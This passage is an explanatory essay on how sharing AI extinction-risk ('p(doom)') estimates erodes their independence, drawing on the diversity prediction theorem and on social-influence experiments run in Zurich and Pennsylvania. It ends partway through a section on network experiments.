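# Herding and Loss of Independence When AI Risk Estimates Are Shared Publicly

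## What is independence worth in a set of AI risk estimates?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online group interested in probability and AI. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, and since then laboratory heads, professors, journalists and bloggers have given figures ranging from well under 1% to above 95%.

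Anyone who gives an estimate now has probably seen someone else's first, and that affects how much a reader can learn from a collection of estimates. If a hundred people work out a probability separately and most land near 10%, their agreement is some evidence that 10% is about right. If ninety-nine of them adjusted their answers to match one well-known figure, the reader has something much closer to a single opinion. The difference is independence, which means that knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. Herding, which means moving one's stated estimate towards other people's for any reason, is one way a group can lose independence, but not the only one.

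### How people arrive at a p(doom) figure

Some figures come from surveys, such as the one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One version of a question asked, with no deadline, how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to that version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how they phrased the question.

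Other figures come from interviews and social media posts, where the speaker chooses what to estimate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this estimate alongside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% and named no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Irving need not disagree, since one person could consistently believe in a 10% risk over ten years and a 50% risk over all time.

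Interviews also have a selection problem. The non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of the large AI laboratories, several of whom spoke about extinction. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, the makers acknowledge that they approached people through their own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety teams are over-represented.

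Forecasting projects try to specify the outcome and the date in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the AI systems that make the forecasts for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A billion deaths is still far short of extinction, so even this estimate is for a different outcome from Hubinger's.

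Averaging risk estimates makes sense only when everyone is estimating the same thing. Hubinger, Irving and Williams each answered a different question, so the spread among their figures only partly reflects disagreement about AI. A chart titled *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar caution. The arithmetic below is for a group that has agreed on one outcome and one deadline.

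### Why a crowd's errors need to differ

The average of many guesses can be close to the truth even when most of the individual guesses are far from it, which is known as the wisdom-of-crowds effect. The statistician Francis Galton gave an early example in 1907, when he found that the median of a group's estimates could be more accurate than the estimates of experts. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) write in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that the effect works if individual errors are large but unbiased, so that they cancel. For example, if two students guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, and one guesses 80 too high and the other 80 too low, their average is exactly right.

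If everyone in the room looks at the jar through the same distorting glass and guesses 80 too high, the average is also 80 too high. Adding ten thousand more students who look through the same glass doesn't change that. Averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from person to person.

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gave this idea an exact form, which he named the diversity prediction theorem. It involves three quantities. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the squared distances between each person's estimate and the truth. Diversity is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Then:

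collective error = average individual error − diversity

Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group average, plus the difference between the group average and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged over the group, the cross-term vanishes because differences from an average sum to zero. The average squared individual error therefore equals diversity (the average squared difference from the group average) plus collective error (the squared error of the group average).

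Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, uses seven forecasts of the 2005 NFL draft to show how diversity reduces a crowd's error. Subtracting the diversity of the forecasts (102.9) from the forecasters' average squared error (137.3) gives the crowd's squared error, 34.4. The crowd beat every forecaster, the best of whom had a squared error of 75. Page adds that a crowd will not always beat its best member but will always do at least as well as its average member.

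The same calculation works for probabilities. Suppose the right answer is 10% and five people estimate 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. They all then see the average and move halfway towards it.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean | Estimate after moving halfway | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 144 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
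| 20 | 100 | 36 | 17 | 49 |
| 33 | 529 | 361 | 23.5 | 182.25 |
| Mean: 14 | Mean: 143.6 | Mean: 127.6 | Mean: 14 | Mean: 47.9 |

Before anyone moves, the group's average is 14, four points from the truth. Its collective error is 16, which by the theorem is the average individual error of 143.6 minus the diversity of 127.6. After the move, four of the five people are nearer the truth, and average individual error has fallen by two thirds, to 47.9. The group's average and collective error haven't changed. Diversity has fallen to 31.9, and that drop accounts for all of the improvement in individual accuracy. An onlooker would see the range shrink from 31 points to 15.5 and might well conclude that the group knows more, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

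The average did not change because everyone moved towards it. If they had all moved halfway towards the person who answered 33, perhaps because that person is famous, the average would have risen to 23.5 and collective error to about 182. If they had moved halfway towards the person who answered 10, collective error would have fallen to 4. So herding can worsen a group's estimate, improve it or leave it unchanged, depending on whom people follow.

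*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the theorem guarantees only that collective error never exceeds average individual error. Greater diversity does not by itself make the average estimate more accurate, because a wild guess raises both diversity and average individual error. Changing the 33 in the example to 53 raises diversity from 127.6 to 343.6, but it also quadruples collective error, from 16 to 64.

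Experiments bear this out. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked people to guess the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The crowd beat most of its members in all three tasks, but its accuracy was poor in some of them, and the researchers found no significant correlation between diversity and collective error. They describe this as a disagreement with the theorem, which seems wrong, since the theorem is an identity and no measurement can contradict it. Their result does contradict the popular reading that a more varied crowd will be more accurate. They also suspect that crowds owe much of their reputation to selective attention, because people remember the striking successes.

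A second misreading treats the theorem as advice to adopt the average. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that the formula has nothing to teach about modesty. In the table, the person who answered 10 was right and became less accurate by deferring, though they had no way of knowing it. The mathematics does support a weaker claim, that the average has a lower expected error than one answer drawn at random. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that this claim holds for many measures of distance from the truth besides squared difference, as long as the measure is strictly convex, which roughly means that each further step away from the truth adds more to the error than the last.

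### How many independent estimates a survey amounts to

The theorem describes one set of answers after the fact. To see what shared error does to a large survey, it helps to ask what error to expect before anyone answers. Page gives the formula in a set of lecture slides. For n people, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + (1/n) × variance + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Bias is the average error across people, variance is how much a single person's estimate scatters, and covariance is how much two people's errors rise and fall together. As the number of estimates n grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the bias and almost all of the covariance remain.

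Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler turned this into a count. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, and assume it is the same for every pair. The average of n such estimates has a variance (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. The average of m independent estimates has a variance 1/m times that of a single estimate. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

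m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is zero, the 2,778 respondents count as 2,778 independent respondents. They count as about 97 if r is 0.01, about 10 if r is 0.1, and about 3 if r is 0.3. Using only the 1,321 people who answered the extinction question barely changes the last three figures, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. A survey ten times the size would have the same upper limit. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

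Suppose a typical respondent's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the average of 2,778 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. If the correlation between respondents' errors were r = 0.1, it would be more than 6 points, and at r = 0.3 about 11. A newspaper that reports the survey's mean to one decimal place implies a precision that the data would have only if the errors were almost independent.

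Nobody knows the value of r for p(doom). Estimating it requires a long series of questions with known answers, which doesn't exist for extinction. Studies in other fields give some sense of how closely experts' judgements can correlate. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models these correlations and collects earlier measurements. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast the number of pages it would sell each year had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations were 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 among economic models and 0.76 to 0.79 among doctors.

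These correlations are between judgements, but r in the formula is the correlation between errors. Two forecasters who are always right, for example, agree perfectly without making any errors. So putting 0.6 into the formula would not show that the survey is worth fewer than two independent people. The measurements do show that the judgements of experts in one field are often correlated, and the effective number falls so steeply with r that even a small correlation between their errors would matter.

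### Shared evidence, shared reasoning and copied numbers

Estimates can agree for three quite different reasons, and only one of them is herding.

People's estimates may be similar because they have seen the same evidence. The staff at *Time* each received the same five pieces of information about the quarter in question, so we would expect their forecasts to resemble each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) treats this case, in which a decision-maker believes that experts' opinions depend on each other because the experts share information. AI researchers read many of the same papers and accounts of incidents. If that evidence is misleading, it will mislead many of them in the same direction, even if none of them has seen another's estimate.

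People may also reason in the same way. Two people who have never met might both estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying three probabilities: that AI far more capable than people arrives this century, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that people fail to stop it. If both use 50%, 40% and 50%, both get 10%. If the method leaves out an important route to catastrophe, both estimates are too low for the same reason. Shared training produces this kind of agreement, and so does a widely read book or essay that lays out the steps.

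Shared evidence alone can make experts' estimates highly correlated, even when they weigh that evidence differently. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's estimate is a weighted average of several cues (pieces of information) plus some random noise. Suppose there are two cues whose correlation is 0.5. One expert gives the first cue twice the weight of the second, and the other expert does the reverse. Leaving out the noise, their estimates still correlate at 0.93. The correlation falls to about 0.65 only when they disagree much more sharply, with each giving the favoured cue nine times the weight of the other. Two people may therefore disagree about which of two considerations matters more and still reach similar estimates, as long as both give some weight to each.

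Finally, people may herd, which means moving their estimates towards other people's, whatever the motive. A researcher who privately thinks 3% may say 8% because the usual figures are around 10%, or because 3% would look complacent beside them. The reason may also be respectable, since other people's numbers are evidence about arguments the researcher has not come across.

All three can raise r, and the formula for the effective number does not distinguish between them, but they differ in what information is lost. When people agree because they have the same evidence, a bigger survey adds little, but the average still reflects that evidence. If they copy each other instead, each person's private information, the 3% and whatever lay behind it, is missing from the published answers, and averaging them later cannot recover it. Hiding other people's answers prevents copying but does nothing about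 a common reading list. Fixing that would require finding people who have read other things.

In practice the three are hard to separate, as a recent experiment with language models shows. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the survey question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping bodies of text, which would give them the same evidence. Developers also train them in similar ways, so they may reason alike. And if the text included published p(doom) figures, as seems likely, some of the answers may do little more than repeat those figures. Nobody can tell from the models' agreement alone which of these happened, and it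 would be a mistake to count their answers as 241 independent estimates.

### Why no outcome will show in time who was right

In most fields, one could settle the matter by waiting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the scoring of expert predictions, had forecasters make measurable predictions with a deadline, then checked them. Harford remarks that this is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" for the death of all humans. If everyone died, nobody would be left to correct the low estimates.

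If a predicted catastrophe does not happen, we learn little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2036, another gave 50%, and none happens. The first had given that result a probability of 95% and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of 1.9. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now put about 66% on the first. Between forecasters who said 5% and 10%, the factor is only 1.06. Forecasters are ordinarily compared over hundreds of questions, but human extinction is a single question.

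Many p(doom) figures cannot be scored even in this weak way. An estimate without a date, such as Irving's, has no deadline at which it can be checked. Williams's figure would no longer apply if governments regulated AI. A high estimate may also prompt precautions that make the outcome less likely, and the forecaster will then look wrong because people listened. In any case, the laboratories and governments that might act on the estimates have to decide before any deadline passes.

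Smaller disasters partly solve this problem. The AI forecasters in Harford's account also predict losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe, and Harford thinks we might well learn something about larger risks from them. A good record on thousand-death accidents is some reason to listen to a forecaster on extinction, but that is a large inference, and nobody can test it directly.

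In the diversity prediction theorem, calculating collective error and average individual error requires the true value, but diversity depends only on the estimates. In the worked example, diversity is 127.6 whether we take the true value to be 10, 0 because the catastrophe never happened, or 100 because it did.

Because collective error cannot be negative, average individual error is always at least as large as diversity. The AI Impacts group, which also ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, published a newer round in September 2026 from answers it had collected in December 2024. The median had risen to 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%. Whatever the truth is, those two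 quarters alone put the average squared error at 72 or more, a typical miss of at least 8.5 percentage points when the median is 10%. So AI researchers' individual estimates must typically be well off, though their average may still be good. If the next survey showed a much narrower spread, that minimum error would fall, but nobody could tell from the narrowing whether the average had moved towards the truth or away from it.

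## What happens to a crowd's answers when its members see each other's?

To test whether a crowd that converges also becomes more accurate, researchers can ask a group questions with known answers, let its members see each other's answers, ask again, and measure whether the group has moved towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues ran such an experiment at ETH Zurich, and much of the later argument about influence in crowds is about how to interpret their results.

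### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues recruited 144 students and ran twelve sessions of twelve people each. Participants sat in separate cubicles, where they could not talk or look anything up, and answered six factual questions about Switzerland. The researchers picked questions that few people could answer exactly but most would have some idea about. Everyone answered each question five times in a row and learned the correct answer only after the fifth.

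The three conditions differed in what people saw between rounds. For two questions, the control condition, they saw only their own previous answer. For another two they also saw the arithmetic mean of the group's twelve answers from the previous round. For the last two they saw all twelve answers and a chart of each person's answers since the start. The questions in each condition varied between sessions, so each condition had 24 groups, four for each question.

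An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20% earned 0.70 and one within 40% earned 0.35. All five answers counted. Participants earned nothing extra for agreeing with, beating or misleading the others, so their only financial reason to move towards someone else's number was that they believed it was closer to the truth.

### Two averages, two verdicts on the crowd

Before asking what influence did to the crowd, the researchers had to establish that the crowd was any good to begin with. These are the averages of everyone's first answers, before anybody had seen anything:

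| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Border with Italy, in km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Zurich's population gain, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The arithmetic mean is too high every time, and for assaults it is more than fourteen times the true figure. Most people guessed low, but a few guessed so high that they raised the mean. The geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, gives those very high guesses much less weight. It is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the answers, which suits questions where people are unsure whether a number is in the hundreds or the thousands.

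The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only 21.3% of cases, while the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, was closer in 77.1%. Whether these students counted as a wise crowd therefore depended on the average used, and Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that this choice leaves "ample room" for tuning. They did the rest of their analysis on logarithms of each answer divided by the true value. Even the geometric mean was less than half the true figure for the questions about the border and rapes.

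### Less variety, a misplaced truth and more confidence

To illustrate what the researchers measured, suppose six people estimate the number of murders, which is actually 198. They then see their arithmetic mean, 302, and each moves halfway towards it.

| First answer | Distance from 198 | Second answer | Distance from 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 148 | 176 | 22 |
| 90 | 108 | 196 | 2 |
| 150 | 48 | 226 | 28 |
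| 220 | 22 | 261 | 63 |
| 400 | 202 | 351 | 153 |
| 900 | 702 | 601 | 403 |

The answers in the second round are much closer together. In the real experiment, the diversity of answers also fell steeply in both conditions with feedback and hardly at all in the control condition, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues called this combination the social influence effect.

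Their second finding concerns where the truth lies among the answers. Suppose an official asks twelve experts for an estimate and assumes that the truth is near the middle of their answers. The researchers devised a wisdom-of-crowd indicator to test how safe that assumption is. They sorted the answers from lowest to highest and paired the lowest with the highest, the second-lowest with the second-highest, and so on. The indicator is the number of pairs that have the truth between them. For twelve people it runs from 6, when the truth lies between the two middle answers, to 0, when it lies outside the whole range.

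In the example, all three pairs of first answers (50 and 900, 90 and 400, 150 and 220) enclose 198, so the group scores 3, the maximum for six people. After the move, the middle pair is 226 and 261, which doesn't enclose 198, so the score falls to 2. In the experiment, the score over rounds two to five was about one point lower in groups with feedback than in the control groups. Someone relying on the groups with feedback would have needed to include one more answer on each side to be sure of enclosing the truth. Lorenz and colleagues called this the range reduction effect.

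The drop was larger when people saw only the mean than when they saw all twelve answers. A later experiment suggests a likely reason. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), 18 groups of twelve answered 42 estimation questions. Some groups saw a selection of other members' answers, and others saw only the geometric mean of such a selection. People moved further towards a single average than towards a list of answers, and further still when they knew that the average summarised more people. Unlike a list, an average hides the disagreement among the answers. Individual accuracy nevertheless improved by about the same amount either way.

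The third finding, the confidence effect, is that participants' confidence rose substantially more with feedback than without it. They rated their certainty privately, from 1 to 6, after their first and fifth answers. Since the groups' averages had not improved much, Lorenz and colleagues concluded that people had mistaken convergence for accuracy. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* reports a separate experiment in which people who talked to each other became more confident than those who did not, without becoming more accurate.

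Agreement is often a reasonable sign of accuracy. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, argue from simulations that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate if their estimates are independent and unbiased. From the second round onwards, the Zurich participants saw answers that had converged partly because everyone had seen the same feedback, so those answers were not independent.

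### Where the results are less tidy

Collective error fell slightly under social influence, mostly in groups that saw the mean, though the statistical tests only partly support the drop. Some retellings get this backwards, including *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reports that the groups ended up further from the truth.

Lorenz and colleagues attribute the improvement to a peculiarity of their questions. On all six, the geometric mean of the first answers was below the truth and the arithmetic mean was above it. People who saw the arithmetic mean tended to revise upwards, which was the right direction for these questions. In the invented example, the arithmetic mean stays at 302 while the geometric mean rises from 194 to 274. That rise makes the geometric mean less accurate if the true figure is 198, but would have made it more accurate if the true figure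 had been 300.

Schweitzer, one of the four researchers, later modelled the general case with a colleague in *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020). In their model, each person moves towards the group's mean but keeps some attachment to their first opinion. Influence improved the crowd's answer only when its initial error was large, and otherwise usually made it worse. The slight gain in Zurich is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with other questions.

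First answers also seemed to vary less in the two conditions with feedback than in the control condition, although nobody had yet seen anyone else's answer. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who knew the group would see their number gave safer answers to avoid the embarrassment of standing out. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. If the explanation is right, a person's estimate can lose some of its independence before that person has seen anyone else's.

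The researchers removed ten answers. Five came from someone who had apparently confused metres with kilometres, and four others seemed to be jokes by participants who entered huge numbers to see how far the group's mean or the chart would jump.

### Did the individuals get better?

Five of the six people in the invented example ended up closer to the truth. On the Zurich pay scale, the group's first answers would have earned 1.05 francs in total and its second answers 3.15. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, compared what participants in the real data would have earned before and after seeing each other's answers, and found that the exchange had also made them individually more accurate. On his reading, their increase in confidence accompanied a real improvement.

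Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accept that individuals improved and say they expected it, since the diversity prediction theorem implies it when diversity falls and collective error stays the same. They object to the inference that this success made participants more confident, because participants rated their certainty before they learned how they had done. Their main worry is that an outsider who later consults the group will hear a range of opinions from confident people and assume the truth lies near the middle, when influence may have shifted the opinions so that it lies at the edge. They call this "collective tunnel vision" and say it arises because people are trying to improve their own answers.

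The evidence about confidence is the weakest part of the case on both sides. Participants rated their certainty on a six-point scale, which cannot be converted into an expected error, so nobody can say whether their confidence grew more than their improvement warranted. It was reasonable for participants to become more confident if their own answers had moved closer to the truth. Greater confidence in the group's average would have been unreasonable, but the researchers did not ask about that.

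Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, state the relationship between the two measures exactly, by applying the theorem before and after people talk:

change in average individual error = change in collective error + change in diversity

On the logarithmic scale used in Zurich, the invented group's collective error rises by 0.11 and its diversity falls by 0.73, so average individual error falls by 0.62. Its members' estimates become more accurate on average, even though the group's average estimate becomes less accurate. Average individual error rises only if collective error rises by more than diversity falls, which requires the group's average estimate to become much less accurate.

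Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed six earlier studies, including the Zurich experiment, which gave them 2,236 cases of one group answering one question. The answers became less diverse in 90% of these cases. In most of the settings they examined, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose average had got worse. Even the people who had been most accurate on other questions tended to improve.

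Farrell and the Zurich researchers therefore disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues treat the wisdom of a crowd as the advantage of asking many people over asking one. That advantage shrinks if influence brings each person's answer closer to the group average, even if nobody's answer gets worse. Someone deciding whether to look at other people's estimates should care about individual error, while someone who plans to average the estimates should care about collective error and collect them before people compare notes.

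### The Pennsylvania experiment

The result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), who report their own experiment in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Earlier research on the Delphi method, in which group members revise their estimates after anonymous feedback, had mostly found that feedback helps. Gürçay and her colleagues suspected that people might need each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

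In the study, University of Pennsylvania undergraduates answered 16 questions, such as the share of deaths in the United States due to heart disease and the height of the tallest building in the world. Between 92 and 96 students took part in each of three conditions. In the control condition, students worked alone and answered each question twice. In the other two, students in groups of 8 to 10 first answered alone. They then saw a table of everyone's estimates and confidence ratings, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again privately. Students in one of these group conditions earned money for their own accuracy, and those in the other for the accuracy of their group's median.

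In both group conditions, second answers were significantly more accurate than first answers on 75% of the questions, while people who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. For the tallest building (2,723 feet), the typical miss fell from 2,093 feet to 948 in the groups paid jointly, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 among people working alone. Gürçay and colleagues report that the groups' second answers were better than those of people working alone on 69% of questions. Their table shows ten significant results out of sixteen for each kind of group, or 62.5%, but the groups did better by either figure. Whether people earned money for themselves or for the group made no consistent difference.

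Answers converged here too, and their spread fell significantly on 88% of questions in the groups paid jointly and on 81% in those paid individually. In each group, the person with the best first answer usually moved less than the others, and the person with the worst moved more on every question. This kind of convergence is healthy because it moves the group towards the people who know most. Even so, the group's estimate after discussion did not beat its best member's first answer on any question.

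Discussion did not help with two of the percentage questions, which asked how many Americans paid no income tax in 2009 because their income was too low (49.5%) and how many have a pet (63%). The typical error on the first was around 30 percentage points before and after discussion. If nearly everyone in a group shares a misconception, discussion gives them little reason to abandon it.

Confidence rose on half the questions in the groups paid individually and on only two in the groups paid jointly. Gürçay and colleagues contrasted this with the Zurich finding, but they asked group members how many others in the group would do worse than they would, whereas the Zurich students rated how certain they were of their own answer. Everyone in a group can become more certain without changing their view of their own rank, so the two results are compatible.

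Both experiments gave the same results once Gürçay and colleagues analysed them in the same way. When they measured error in the Zurich data as the plain distance between each answer and the truth, with tests suited to people who answer more than once, influence helped there as well. When they used the Zurich researchers' logarithmic measure on their own data, they reached virtually the same conclusions as the Zurich researchers, so they see no conflict between the two data sets. They also claim that the groups' aggregate estimates were more accurate than those of people working alone, but the main tests they report compare individuals' errors, which usually shrink anyway.

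The Pennsylvania experiment cannot show whether reasons help more than numbers, because every group that saw the numbers also had the chat. The researchers had three people code what participants wrote. Groups in which people offered more estimates, or changed them, were somewhat more accurate, but the content of the chat explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and the coders barely agreed on when someone had changed an estimate.

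### From murder statistics to p(doom)

Some features of the Zurich experiment carry over fairly directly to AI risk estimates. People often see p(doom) as a bare number or a survey average. The answers are also similarly lopsided, with most low and a few very high.

If everyone who answered the extinction question in the survey by Grace and colleagues had moved halfway towards its mean of 16.2%, the median would have risen from 5% to 10.6%. If they had moved halfway towards the median instead, the median would have stayed at 5% and the mean would have fallen to 10.6%. Newspapers could push opinion up or down by choosing which average to report, without reporting anything false. Jayles and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to other people's estimates when these were higher than their own. If that is true of probabilities, a published mean would pull low estimates up more strongly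 than a published median would pull high ones down.

Unlike people who state a p(doom), the Zurich students earned money for being right. Lorenz and colleagues criticise earlier conformity studies for not rewarding accuracy, since participants then lose nothing by going along with the group. They presume that herding is stronger on questions with no correct answer to check against, but they did not test this. The lack of payment could also weaken herding. A student who thinks the group knows better has a financial reason to move towards its answer, while a researcher filling in an unpaid survey may not bother to recall what others have said.

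The students were also equals, each one of twelve anonymous participants. The researchers deliberately left out leadership, persuasion and authority, as when a criminologist announces that he knows the number of victims. Public discussion of AI risk includes many people in the criminologist's position, such as laboratory heads and well-known professors. Some of them explain their reasons at length, which makes the discussion more like the Pennsylvania chats, though it is much larger and its participants are far less equal.

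Nobody can calculate the collective error or the wisdom-of-crowd indicator for p(doom), but the formula for individual error holds whatever the true probability is. If a group of researchers moved closer together, their individual estimates would be more accurate on average, unless the error of the group's average estimate rose by more than the diversity fell. A researcher who wants the best personal estimate therefore has good reason to look at other people's, but the reader of a survey would be better served if its respondents had not looked.

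Both experiments could measure influence only because participants wrote down an answer before seeing anyone else's. For p(doom), that first answer is usually missing. Someone who says 10% today may have read a dozen other estimates before forming their own, and may not know what they would have said without them.

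## When does seeing other people's answers make a crowd more accurate?

The students in Zurich who got feedback all saw the same thing, either their group's average or its full list of answers. Outside a laboratory, people see only some of the answers, and they trust some people more than others. Much of the later research is about how these differences affect a group's average, and most of it builds on a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974.

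### What happens when people keep averaging

In the DeGroot model, each person starts with an independent estimate. In every round they replace it with a weighted average of their own estimate and the estimates of their contacts, meaning the people whose answers they can see. If a is the weight someone gives to their own estimate, then:

new estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of contacts' estimates

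If everyone is connected, directly or through other people, repeating this step brings the group to a single estimate, which is a weighted average of the initial estimates. The weights depend on who can see whom and on how much people trust their own estimates.

Suppose four people estimate 2, 4, 6 and 20, an average of 8, and each gives half the weight to their own estimate. In a ring, each person sees the two people next to them. In a star, one person sees everyone and the other three see only that person. After one round, their estimates are:

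| First estimate | Ring | Star with the 20 in the centre | Star with the 2 in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Mean: 8 | Mean: 8 | Mean: 12 | Mean: 6 |

The ring keeps the average at 8 because everyone has the same number of contacts. Each person's estimate makes up half of what each of their two neighbours sees, so it counts once across the group. In the star, the central person's estimate is all that the other three see, while each of theirs is a third of what the central person sees. The average therefore moves towards the central person's estimate.

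A bigger star has the same problem. When everyone puts the same weight on their own estimate, a person's share of long-run influence is proportional to their number of contacts. In a star of 40 people, the central person has 39 contacts and the others have one each, so the central person accounts for 39/78, or half, of the final estimate. This is an example of centralised influence, in which one or a few people's estimates count far more than the rest when people revise.

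When everyone has equal influence, the average stays the same, along with any error it started with. The average can improve if some people revise their estimates less than others. In a network where everyone has the same number of contacts, a person's long-run influence is proportional to 1/(1 − a), where a is the weight they give their own estimate. Someone with a weight of 0.8 has two and a half times the influence of someone with a weight of 0.5.

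Suppose the right answer for the four people is 5, and all of them see the group's average of 8. The two who said 4 and 6 know the subject and keep their answers, while the other two move halfway to the average, from 2 and 20 to 5 and 14. The group's average falls to 7.25, which is closer to the right answer, without anyone having to work out who knew the subject.

### Do better-informed people move less?

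In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) looked for this pattern in the Zurich data. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far each person moved between their first and second answers as a fraction of the distance to what the group had said. They called this fraction the social weight, which is 0 for someone who ignores the group and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. The typical value was about 0.53, but many people hardly moved and many others moved nearly all the way.

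The researchers then took the geometric mean of the first answers given by the people who had resisted influence. They found a distinct group of resisters on four of the six questions:

| Question | True value | Whole crowd | People who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border with Italy, in km | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | 171 to 177 |

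The crowd's figures are lower than the geometric means of all 144 first answers, presumably because they leave out people who never saw anyone else's answer and so have no social weight. For population density, the researchers had to identify the resisters with a different method, which looks for clusters of similar people.

They suggest why resisters might know more. A straight line along the border between Switzerland and Italy is about 288 km long. People who estimated the border that way might have known their method was crude and been willing to accept a higher number. People who remembered how much the border winds would have had reason to reject a figure far below their own.

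People's stated confidence was much less useful. Most resisters rated their certainty as low, and differences in stated confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in social weight. When Madirolas and de Polavieja averaged the answers of the most confident people, the result did not differ significantly from the whole crowd's.

The gains in the table probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried seven versions of it on questions whose answers they already knew. The crowd had guessed too low on all four questions, so any rule that favored people with higher answers would have looked good. Mostly different people resisted on each question, so someone who resists on one is not necessarily a good estimator in general. Still, a quite different experiment found the same link between accuracy and resistance.

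### Equal networks and stars of forty people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, designed an experiment around the DeGroot model. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. In 13 groups, everyone had four contacts. Another 13 were star networks with a randomly chosen central person. In the remaining eight, the controls, nobody saw anyone else's answers.

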